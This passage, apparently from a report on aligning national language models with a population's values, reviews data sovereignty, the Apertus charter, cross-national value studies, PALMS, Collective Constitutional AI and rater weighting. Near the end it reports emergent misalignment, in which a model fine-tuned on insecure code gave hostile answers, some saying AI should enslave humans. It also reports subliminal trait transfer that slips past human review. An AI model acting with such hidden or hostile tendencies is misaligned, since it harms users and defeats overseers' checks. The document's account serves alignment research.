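- **Authority to control:** they should decide how others collect, describe and use it.
- **Responsibility:** those who work with the data should show how their work supports the people's self-determination.
- **Ethics:** the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later reuse.

The principles were a response to the open-data movement, whose widely used criteria are that data be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A collection can meet all four even if none of the profit from it goes to the people who supplied the data.

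Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put collective control into practice. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to train a program that turns spoken Māori into text, but it does not publish them. Under its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, Te Hiku is the guardian of the data rather than the owner. Outsiders need permission to use the data, and their use has to benefit Māori. Jernite and colleagues cite a Māori data sovereignty licence as an example of an agreement that a data provider should be free to bring to a host, since a standard licence may not reflect what the community cares about. A speech recogniser produces no opinions on contested questions that could be compared with a survey. The community's values instead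 govern who may use the data and for what.

Control of this kind conflicts with open release, and there are good reasons for both. The audits of Dolma and CulturaX were possible only because anyone could download the text. If a community's collection is closed, outsiders can't check whether it favours the elders, officials or families who run it. But Jernite and colleagues note that Wikipedia's licences limit contributors' say over how others use their work, and that some Indigenous communities fear outsiders will exploit what they share there. A community can reduce the conflict by letting auditors it trusts run searches on the host's computers and publish the counts without the text. Starting with restricted access also makes sense, because a community can open its collection later but can't recall copies that strangers have already made.

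### A Swiss charter and a Chinese judge

The most deliberately Swiss part of Apertus came after pretraining. The researchers wrote a charter of 11 articles on how an AI system should behave, drawing on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and respect for cultural diversity. Many of the articles would suit any careful assistant, such as those on accuracy, courtesy and preventing harm. The seventh, on collective decisions, is more distinctive because it directs the system to favour consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones, and gradual change over abrupt change.

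The team then asked 163 Swiss residents, recruited through the online panel Prolific and a university laboratory, how far chatbots should follow each article. About 88 per cent passed an attention check. With neutral answers excluded, agreement averaged 97.3 per cent and was never below 92.6 per cent. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say these results give them confidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

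The survey suggests that few Swiss people would object to the charter, but without a comparison sample from another country, it can't show which articles are distinctively Swiss. People in most countries would probably want accurate answers and protection for children. Each article also combines at least three clauses, and respondents had no way to object to just one of them. They ranked verified facts and sound reasoning well ahead of the rest, and placed collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss of the eleven articles, among the least important.

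The team then used other models to turn the charter into training data. It sorted its prompts into 380,537 ordinary ones and 72,698 controversial ones. This sorting was uncertain, since people who checked a sample agreed unanimously on only 52 per cent of the items. Five models from two foreign families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and an earlier version of Apertus wrote candidate answers. Using the charter, one of the five, Qwen3-32B, then rated each answer to the controversial prompts from 1 to 9.

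A Chinese model decided which answers, many of them by American and Chinese models, best followed Swiss principles. That might work, but the check on the judge was too weak to show it. The team told a model to make a good answer worse in several steps, with faults such as wrong dates, contradictions and typing errors, and looked at whether the judge's scores fell. This tests whether the judge can spot those faults, but not whether it would mark down a well-written answer that ignored minority views or pushed for sudden change. A better check would have been to ask a varied group of Swiss residents to rate a few hundred of the same answers.

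The researchers wrote the charter themselves, and the public could then only approve or reject whole articles. The researchers plan to open the charter to wider revision.

### Whether Chinese models have Chinese values

China is the best available test of whether models built in a country reflect that country's values. Its companies train leading models, a very large population writes in Chinese, and the government requires the models to embody "socialist core values". Two studies published within four months of each other in 2025 reached opposite conclusions.

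In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu. They wrote 200 prompts about two of the dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to describe national cultures, individualism (as opposed to collectivism) and power distance (the extent to which people accept that power is unequally shared). In one prompt, a software engineer must choose between a project that could make her career and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to protect most of her time for her own project, while ERNIE Bot told her that the team came first. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and −1.05 for power distance, while ERNIE Bot scored −0.89 and 0.76. Each model's scores were close to Hofstede's figures for its home country, and the researchers concluded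 that models inherit a "cultural gene" from their training text.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The study used two questionnaires that people in both countries had already answered. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks respondents how well 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity describe them. The other was 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified.

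| | Fenech-Borg and colleagues | Haslett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 American, 1 Chinese | 10 American, 10 Chinese |
| Questions | 200 new prompts | 36 moral statements and 19 survey questions |
| Answers to each question | 1 | 20 in each condition |
| Human comparison | Hofstede's national scores | 1,032 people for the statements, 5,165 for the survey |
| Finding | Each model resembles its home country | Both groups of models resemble Americans more |

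Haslett and colleagues first removed each respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings, then measured how far the pattern of a model's ratings matched each person's. A score of 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relationship. On the survey questions, models' scores were about 0.30 higher for Americans than for Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral statements, the gap was about 0.18, with no detectable difference between Chinese and American models. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

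This study is much stronger than the one by Fenech-Borg and colleagues. It has more models, repeated answers and real people who answered the same questions. Fenech-Borg and colleagues compared two products, so they can't separate the effect of a country from the effect of a company. They also asked each question once, at a setting that makes answers vary. Their result depends partly on the question format, since both models looked more extreme in forced dilemmas than when they completed sentences. Fenech-Borg and colleagues acknowledge that Hofstede's averages hide the variety of opinion within each country.

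The later study has weaknesses too. Five models refused to answer some survey questions and were left out of the main comparison. Two of them, GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.5, are closely related to the two models in the August study, though both were included for the moral statements. The measure also favours whichever country's people agree more with one another. On the moral statements, even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so a model that matched that average exactly would still show some of the American lead. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that all 20 models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did.

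The two studies also measured different things, so both could be partly right. The American lead came largely from the statements about care, which Americans and models rated highly and Chinese respondents did not. On the survey, it came from a few questions, including those on homosexuality, casual sex and corporal punishment. Removing the statements about authority and loyalty, which are closest to what Fenech-Borg and colleagues measured, made the American lead larger. A 2024 study by Xuelin Liu and others, cited by Haslett and colleagues, gives some support for a difference on collectivism. Two American models gave more individualist answers and two Chinese models gave more collectivist ones, though the only people in that comparison were 30 Chinese students.

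Neither study tested views about the state, the subject on which Chinese developers face the most pressure. The World Values Survey lacks Chinese answers to some questions about political regimes and security. A model's answers could easily match American views on divorce and Beijing's views on the Communist Party, especially since scripted news made a model's answers more favourable to the government in the state-media experiments.

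### Where the American answers might come from

Haslett and colleagues suggest several causes and call them speculation, because the companies keep their training data secret.

About half of the text on the web is in English, so a company that needs trillions of tokens will collect a lot of English text wherever it is based. This probably explains part of the models' lean towards Americans, but English text is not the same as American opinion. It also doesn't explain why the Chinese models, which presumably trained on more Chinese, leaned almost as far. A developer could test the explanation by training two models that differ only in their share of English text and giving both the same questionnaires.

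Chinese companies may also have trained on answers written by American models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing so, and DeepSeek's model has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. Copying would explain why models from rival companies resemble one another, and research has shown that some traits pass from one model to another through the text it writes. But copying would not explain where the American models got their values, and many companies besides DeepSeek would have to have done it. The practice is common outside China. The developers of Apertus and Japan's LLM-jp-4 both disclose that foreign models wrote or scored much of their post-training data.

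The third possibility is that developers everywhere use similar methods. Many train assistants to be "helpful, honest and harmless", and avoiding harm is close to what the moral questionnaire measures as care. Removing the care statements shrank the American lead by about a third, which fits this explanation well. The explanation fits the survey results less well, because someone has to decide whether corporal punishment or casual sex is harmful before applying a rule about harm.

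Researchers can check some of this without confidential information, because Alibaba publishes base versions of some Qwen models as well as the finished assistants. If the base versions already lean towards Americans, pretraining is the likelier source. If the lean appears only in the assistants, the cause lies in the later stages of training. A national project needs to know which, because a new text collection will do little to change values that come from fine-tuning.

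### What a sovereign model can claim

The cultural tests that Hernández-Cano and colleagues report measure knowledge rather than values. One of them, SwitzerlandQA, has 9,167 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, on subjects such as geography, festivals, political institutions and health insurance rules. Before post-training, the larger Apertus model answered 60.2 per cent correctly, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a model of similar size, answered 72.7 per cent correctly. Development in Switzerland did not make Apertus more accurate about the country than a Chinese model, so it can hardly guarantee that Apertus reflects Swiss values. Even a perfect score would not show that it does, because someone can know exactly how Swiss referendums work and think them a bad idea.

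If a model has been tested only on language and facts, its makers can still say that it writes the national language well, that they respected the wishes of website owners, and that residents can inspect the model and keep running it if a foreign supplier withdraws. These benefits may be reason enough to build a model for a language that commercial models handle badly. But its makers can't say that it reflects the nation's values until they have compared its answers with those of the nation's people.

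Apertus is unusually well suited to such a test because its makers published the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Researchers could put the same contested questions to the versions from before and after the charter training, and compare both sets of answers with those of a representative sample of Swiss residents. Under the charter, the model should be neutral and treat several viewpoints fairly, so researchers should look for an Overton match with the views people hold in Geneva, Zurich and the Romansh-speaking valleys.

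## Writing examples and principles that carry the intended values

Apertus learned its Swiss charter from answers that other models had written and rated. A developer can also ask people to write the answers, and an early OpenAI experiment suggested that very few answers might be enough.

### Eighty written answers

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes a seven-step process for changing how OpenAI's GPT-3 answered questions on sensitive subjects. The developer picks the topics, describes how the model should behave on each, writes questions, writes answers that fit the descriptions, fine-tunes the model on them, tests it, and fixes any weaknesses the tests reveal.

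The researchers chose eight categories, including health, relationships, terrorism and political opinion. For human characteristics, they wrote in their description that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They turned this into an outline for answering the question "What makes a person beautiful?" and gave it to a professional writer, whose answer explained that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. They trained the model only on the question and answer, not on the description or outline.

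The finished training set in OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) had 80 answers of 40 to 340 words each. Only ten dealt with subjects on which GPT-3 had done badly, and the other 70 covered history, science, government policy and similar topics. The whole set was about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth the size of GPT-3's original 570 gigabytes of training data.

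Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes and compared each with the unchanged model and with a control fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Every model answered 40 new questions three times. Three raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the description. The models trained on the 80 answers scored significantly higher in every category, and the largest models improved most. Since 34 of the 40 questions were not closely related to anything in the training set, the models had learned more than a few set replies. Fine-tuning barely reduced their general abilities. On 12 of 18 tests, mostly of arithmetic and language, the largest model stayed within 1 per cent of its earlier accuracy, and on the rest within 3 per cent.

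Some of the improvements were small, though, such as the rise in the average rating for answers about terrorism from 3.26 to 3.47. The training also replaced some prejudices with others. The word that the largest model most typically linked with Jewish people changed from a derogatory term to "intelligence", which is still a stereotype.

The control was also weak because its passages were not answers to questions, so part of the advantage over it may have come from practice at answering. A better control would use the same 80 questions with answers that take other positions. Solaiman and Dennison suggest a comparison with a set that expresses the opposite values.

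This method gives a lot of power to whoever writes the descriptions. In this case, two researchers wrote them, drawing mainly on American and international human rights law. The quality of the writing matters too. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself, and the model's answers were as poor as hers and apparently more biased.

Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the 80 answers worked by drawing out similar text that GPT-3 had processed in pretraining. If so, the method will work less well for cultures that the pretraining text hardly covers, and 80 answers in Romansh may achieve much less than 80 in English. This is another reason to include a group's arguments in the pretraining text.

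A Czech developer could follow the same steps. The developer might write in the description that when a user asks about caring for a parent, the model should explain the main views Czechs hold, apply them to the user's circumstances and let the user decide. People who hold each view should then check that the written answers present it as they would.

### Training on a group's survey answers

Existing survey answers can also serve as examples, so nobody has to write new ones. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports a September 2026 attempt to correct models for the groups whose opinions they matched worst. The researchers asked three open models to rate how important God is in a person's life, from 1 to 10, on behalf of 63 groups defined by country (the United States, China or Slovakia), sex, age and education. Each model answered 100 times for each group.

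The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models, Bielik-11B from Poland and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. For each model, they picked the five groups whose answers were furthest from the model's. Bielik's five were all American and Qwen's were all Chinese. The training examples were other questions from the World Values Survey, each paired with the group's most common answer. There were 1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen. None concerned religion, so that any improvement on the question about God would have to come from something more general. The training took less than 15 minutes on one chip because the method, called LoRA, trains a small set of extra numbers without changing the model's existing ones.

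| Average change in distance | Bielik, trained on American groups | Qwen, trained on Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | 16.8% closer | 13.9% further away |
| Other American groups | 6.3% further away | 13.5% closer |
| Slovak groups | 10.4% closer | 1.6% further away |
| Other Chinese groups | 50.2% further away | 27.6% further away |

After training, Bielik matched all five of its target groups better but matched Chinese people worse. The five groups it matched worst had all been American before training, and afterwards all five were Chinese people aged 50 or over. Its distance from Chinese men over 65 with little education more than tripled. The average distance across the 58 non-target groups did not change significantly, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the harm.

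The researchers believe that Bielik learned something about American culture from the survey answers, but practice with survey questions may simply have led both models to pick higher numbers. Bielik gave higher numbers after training, and so did Qwen for the Chinese group whose answers the paper plots. Higher numbers fit a religious population better than a secular one, which would explain why the researchers' table shows both models moving closer to Americans and further from the Chinese, even though each had trained on a different population. The researchers could check this by training another copy on the same questions with the answers shuffled between groups. They suggest that Qwen failed because it is smaller or because of its earlier safety training, but they tested neither idea.

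Using only each group's most common answer also hides disagreement within the group. If 40 per cent of a group choose one answer and the rest are spread over nine others, the training set will contain only the first, which teaches that opinion as though everyone in the group held it. A developer who wants the model's answers to match the group's spread of opinion would need several copies of each question, with the answers in the right proportions, and would still have to watch for the exaggeration that Liu, Xu and colleagues found.

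In this study, the researchers didn't test whether the training damaged other abilities, such as mathematics or writing, and they used only one survey question in one wording. A developer who tries the method should repeat the ability tests from before the training and measure every group again, including groups in countries the project doesn't serve if people there will use the model.

Examples written in the population's language do not necessarily carry its values. The study cites 2024 work by Yuu Jinnai, who found that English examples reflecting Japanese moral norms worked better for a Japanese model than Japanese examples reflecting Western norms.

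### Which training stage sets the stances

A developer can put the intended values into fine-tuning examples, preference data or both. Bhatia and colleagues compared the two stages by tracking four base models, two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3, throughout post-training. They saved a copy of each model every 100 or 500 steps and tested the copies on their 550 questions to see when each stance changed.

Supervised fine-tuning set most of the stances early in all four models, and the small Llama model's early jump in neutral answers on immigration was one of the larger changes. Preference optimisation on two popular public data sets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, usually changed little, because the chosen and rejected answers differ mostly in length, tone or style. Exceptions included SimPO's effect on climate change and one run in which PPO, the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human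 feedback, raised support on the same topic by 20 points.

To find out whether the data or the algorithms were responsible, Bhatia and colleagues made their own preference data. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, write one answer in favour and one against. In one version of the data the supportive answer was always the chosen one, and in the other version the opposing answer was. These are the results for the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat:

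| Stance of the chosen answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for immigration | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Opposition to immigration | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Support for abortion | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Opposition to abortion | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Support for the death penalty | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| Opposition to the death penalty | +14 | +81 | −1 |

The figures are changes, in percentage points, in the probability of the chosen stance. With the same data, one algorithm nearly reversed the model's position and another barely changed it. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point, which may be why it had so little effect. SimPO has no such penalty, but it stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers once the gap reaches a set margin.

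Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards and only partly overcomes the others. That fits their results on immigration, but on abortion DPO shifted the model's stance almost completely in either direction. A developer shouldn't rely on careful fine-tuning to protect a model's values from later preference data.

PPO's effect is not always so small. It raised opposition to immigration by 37 points in a model already fine-tuned on Alpaca. The paper reports identical changes for a Llama and a Qwen model in this condition, so one set is probably a mistake, but either way PPO had a large effect on a model with a different starting point.

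The most practical lesson for a developer is to compare the stances in each preference pair before training. If the Czech developer's raters always prefer the answer that tells a daughter to take her mother in, the answers in each pair differ in values, and training on them may override the balanced examples from the previous stage. If both answers take the same position, the model will learn style from them. The developer should also repeat the stance test after each stage, since they can't tell from a single test at the end which data caused a change.

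Bhatia and colleagues point to a 2026 analysis by Josh Engels and others, who found that fine-tuning also accounts for the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models. But all these experiments start with a base model, so they don't measure what pretraining contributes. Tice and colleagues' experiments with stories about AI show that pretraining text can still affect behaviour after post-training.

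### Principles drafted by the public

Many more people could read and debate a page or two of principles than would read thousands of training examples. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this point in favour of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles, or "constitution". With ordinary human feedback, the values are spread across many separate choices by paid raters, where outsiders can hardly see them.

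The method turns principles into training data in two stages. In the first, the model answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies, criticises its answers against a principle, and rewrites them. The rewritten answers become fine-tuning examples. In the second, the model writes two answers to each request, and a model judges which fits a principle better. These judgments become preference data for reinforcement learning.

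Anthropic wrote its first constitution itself. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the American public to write another. They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not match them on race. The researchers left out people who had never heard of generative AI because such people had struggled with the task in a trial.

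The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before they could add any, which reduced repetition and nonsense. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, hateful, incomprehensible and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a list of principles can't give a model the means to report anything.

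To choose among the 275, they used a score that rewards agreement between groups. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the score multiplies the two levels of support:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement scores 0.77 if 90 per cent of one group and 85 per cent of the other agree with it, and 0.67 if the figures are 95 and 70 per cent. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The second statement would therefore have been left out, even if the first group were twice the size of the second and about 87 per cent of all participants supported it.

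Merging similar statements left 75 clauses. The last step was to reword each clause as an instruction to the judging model, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) later used the 75 clauses to test other models.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, because every statement needed the support of at least 72.3 per cent of each group to pass. But the rule protects only the two groups that emerged from the voting. A religious minority spread across both could oppose a clause unanimously and still lose. The rule also favours statements that hardly anyone would dispute, so it gives little guidance on questions that divide people. Huang and colleagues did not ask participants how to resolve conflicts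 between principles such as honesty and kindness, and left that to the model.

### What the public's principles changed

About half of the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the requests and the random settings. The two models did equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics. In a standard bias test, the public model showed less bias on all nine social characteristics, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. Their harmlessness ratings showed a barely significant difference, but the paper labels that score inconsistently,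 so it is hard to tell which model did better.

In conversation, the public model was more likely than the standard model to answer contentious questions that evidence can settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

On political questions, however, the public model's answers to the OpinionQA survey were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans at every point from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. The public had asked for an impartial assistant, which would not answer surveys the way the public does.

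A population's wishes about how an AI system should behave are distinct from its opinions on other subjects. A model that follows those wishes can move away from the population's opinions, and this need not be a failure. A developer should decide in advance which of the two the system is meant to reflect, since a weak match with public opinion on OpinionQA would count against a survey simulator but in favour of a neutral assistant.

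It is also unclear how well the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow each specific principle. Huang and colleagues had looked only for differences that seemed to match the constitution. They also trained both models on the same harmful requests, and acknowledged that requests suited to the public's principles might have worked better. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest why. A clause about clear language teaches a model nothing if both candidate answers are equally clear, and harmful requests may seldom produce answers that differ in clarity. For each clause, a developer could write requests on which a good and a bad answer would plainly differ, train the model on some of them and test it on the rest.

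How broad or narrow the principles are also matters. *C3AI* cites earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made an assistant relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. For example, "Be fair to older people" would leave more to the judging model's interpretation than "Explain the parent's interests as well as the child's."

### OpenAI asks for comments

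OpenAI wrote its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, before consulting the public about it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. In February 2025, the company reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people each reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. OpenAI found that their views largely agreed with the Model Spec, and it changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

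According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the company turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, postponed some, and set others aside as impractical or contrary to its principles. It also released the data, so outsiders can look for disagreements it missed.

A survey like this can find rules that people dislike, but it is less likely to find rules the company never thought of. In the Polis exercise, by contrast, participants could put their own statements to a vote. Broad agreement can also hide regional differences, because a sample of 1,000 people across dozens of countries includes only a few dozen from each. And OpenAI still decided which changes to make. The survey gives some evidence that the Model Spec is acceptable to many people, but very little about whether the models reflect the values of any one population.

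### What model-written examples bring with them

Whether the principles come from a company or the public, models usually write most of the examples that put them into practice, because models are fast and cheap. Those examples can also reflect the models' own values.

The WildChat and Alpaca datasets show how training examples can carry values that no one intended. Bhatia and colleagues classified 72.3 per cent of the WildChat conversations on their topics as neutral. In a sample of 500 of these, 62 per cent were refusals and 38 per cent gave a balanced account. The researchers attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that wrote the replies. In Alpaca, 67 per cent of the examples supported the topic they discussed. Its answers came from text-davinci-003, the model that almost always approved of Joe Biden in Santurkar and colleagues' test.

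Someone reading a few of these examples would probably see nothing wrong, because a single polite refusal or supportive answer about fair pay is reasonable. The lean appears only when somebody counts the stances on each topic across the whole set. The count should separate refusals from balanced answers, because a model that learns to refuse will not tell the daughter what Czechs think about caring for a parent. A developer can give the writing model explicit instructions about stance, as Bhatia and colleagues did for their preference pairs, and then have people read a sample to check that the model followed them.

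Counting stances doesn't help when the examples contain no opinions. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. Harmful tendencies could pass from one model to another in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

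The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models, which suggests an explanation. Two copies of a model start with the same internal numbers. If one copy changes and the other learns to imitate its output, even on an unrelated task, the second copy's internal numbers shift in the same direction. The pattern in the output has little effect on a model that started with different internal numbers, and a person reading the list would find no meaning in it.

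Reading the training examples would not have revealed the preference for owls. The useful evidence is a record of which model wrote each example, what base model it came from, and what instructions and training it had received. Developers often train a model on data written by that model or an earlier version of it, and hidden traits pass on most easily in this case. LLM-jp-4 and Apertus were both trained partly on such data, though this doesn't show that either picked up anything unwanted. If the model writing the data has a known fault, filtering its output is not enough, and the developer should use another model. Choosing one from a different family lowers the risk of hidden transfer, although the new model's visible opinions will still get into the data.

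People who read training examples may also spot a fault without foreseeing its consequences. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and later experiments produced it by training models on bad medical advice.

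In one comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a computer security class. The model trained on this version did not go on to give hostile answers. The model trained on the original requests seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people dangerous code, and applied it elsewhere.

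PALMS depends on much the same ability. Eighty answers could change a model's replies to questions unlike any of them because models generalise from a few examples, including bad ones. A reviewer who knows programming could spot the insecure code, but might reasonably expect it only to make the model a worse programmer.

Reviewers therefore need to read each answer together with its request, because the same text can be honest in one context and deceitful in another. They should also consider what the answer implies about the assistant's attitude to the user. Suppose the Czech developer's examples present every view on family duty correctly but scold daughters who hesitate. Reviewers who only counted stances would miss the problem, yet the model might start to scold people about money, religion or their health. The developer can find out only by testing the model on subjects the examples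 never mention and comparing it with a copy trained without those examples.

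## Recruiting and weighting the people who give feedback

Preference data can override carefully balanced fine-tuning examples, so the people who supply it have a lot of influence over the finished model. A developer has to decide whom to recruit as raters and how much weight to give each rater's judgment.

Many developers get feedback from a convenience pool, meaning people who are easy to reach, such as a labelling company's contractors, workers on a crowdsourcing site or users who volunteer their ratings. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF data set contains 169,352 comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 people made these comparisons, and that 28 of those people made most of them. The published data do not show who made each comparison, so nobody can give under-represented raters more weight.

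Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected people's ratings of 21 models and used them to simulate a small group choosing one model for everybody. From a sample of Americans that roughly matched the census, they repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random, took the model those people rated highest, and calculated how much the whole sample liked it. Smaller groups more often picked a model that the whole sample liked less. Groups of 100 men also chose worse for the whole sample than mixed groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 White people seemed to choose better for the whole sample but worse for everyone who was not White.

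A better pool would not have pleased everyone either, since even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being an American participant's favourite among the models they were shown.

### Two broader pools

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through the online panel Prolific. They chose 300 people in the United States and 300 in Britain to match each country's census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies and capped the number of participants in each, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample.

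Participants first filled in a survey about their background and their use of AI. They described their own values, rated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, and wrote instructions for an imaginary AI model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale later analysed these instructions. Each person then held two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something that divides their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model that scored highest. This produced 68,371 ratings, each linked to the rater's profile. The task took about 70 minutes at £9 an hour, which puts the wages at roughly £16,000, so cost is a weak reason for large developers to use narrower pools.

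PRISM leaves out anyone who doesn't speak English or doesn't use Prolific, and its participants are more likely to be White, Western and educated than people worldwide. They were born in 75 countries, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that the data set covers only one country in Africa and two in South America. PRISM's researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so the ratings provide little evidence of what people want from a long answer.

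Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, worked with two separate groups of people. The first was 15,000 survey respondents in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov matched each country's sample to the population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Each person read 20 everyday requests in a local language, such as one for travel advice, and chose between four answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's ordinary reply.

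The second group, 3,603 people whom the researchers hired through a labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, produced the published data set, Community Alignment. Within this group, the researchers built balanced samples for all five countries, but only on age, gender and ethnicity. The representative sample of 15,000 people answered the survey and did not produce Community Alignment.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
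|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in balanced samples | none | 473 (US and UK) | 2,215 (all five countries) |
| Typical conversations per rater | unknown | 6 | 26 |

Community Alignment has no data from any other country, and people who work for a labelling platform may differ from their neighbours in ways that age, gender and ethnicity do not capture. The dataset has two unusual strengths. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared requests, so researchers can see how opinion divides on the same answers, and raters explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons.

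The survey also exposed a problem that recruitment cannot solve. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 leading models in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a position held by only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. Developers usually produce the answers for raters by running a model several times. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, none of four such answers leaned towards tradition, or towards economic and physical security. A devout Czech rater choosing among four secular answers about an ageing mother can't teach the model anything about her faith.

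To fix this, the researchers asked one model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent. Models trained towards a particular value on these sets usually beat the originals 70 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for models trained on ordinary sets. GPT-4o stood in for the raters and also judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn a value from varied answers, but not how well they would learn it from real people.

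### Quotas and weights

If the people giving feedback don't match the population, a developer can correct this with quotas, which limit how many members of each group take part, or with weights, which change how much each person's feedback counts.

Suppose a population is half group A and half group B, and the developer's pool has 150 people from A and 50 from B. A person's weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool:

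weight for A = 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 0.67

weight for B = 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2

Now suppose 40 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B approve of an answer. That makes 60 people from A and 40 from B, so the unweighted approval is 100 out of 200, or 50 per cent. With the weights it is

(60 × 0.67 + 40 × 2) ÷ 200 = 0.6

or 60 per cent, which is what a half-and-half population would say.

The correction has a price, because the result now depends heavily on 50 people. Survey researchers express the price as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise estimate:

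effective size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 200² ÷ (150 × 0.67² + 50 × 2²), or 40,000 ÷ 267, which is about 150. The developer paid 200 people, but their weighted answers are only as precise as those of 150 equally weighted people, so the margin of error grows from about 7 points to about 8.

The loss is severe when the pool is more lopsided. If only 10 of the 200 people came from B, each would need a weight of 10 and count as much as 19 people from A. The effective sample size would be 38. Weighting also can't supply opinions that nobody in the pool holds, and it magnifies anything unusual about those 10 people.

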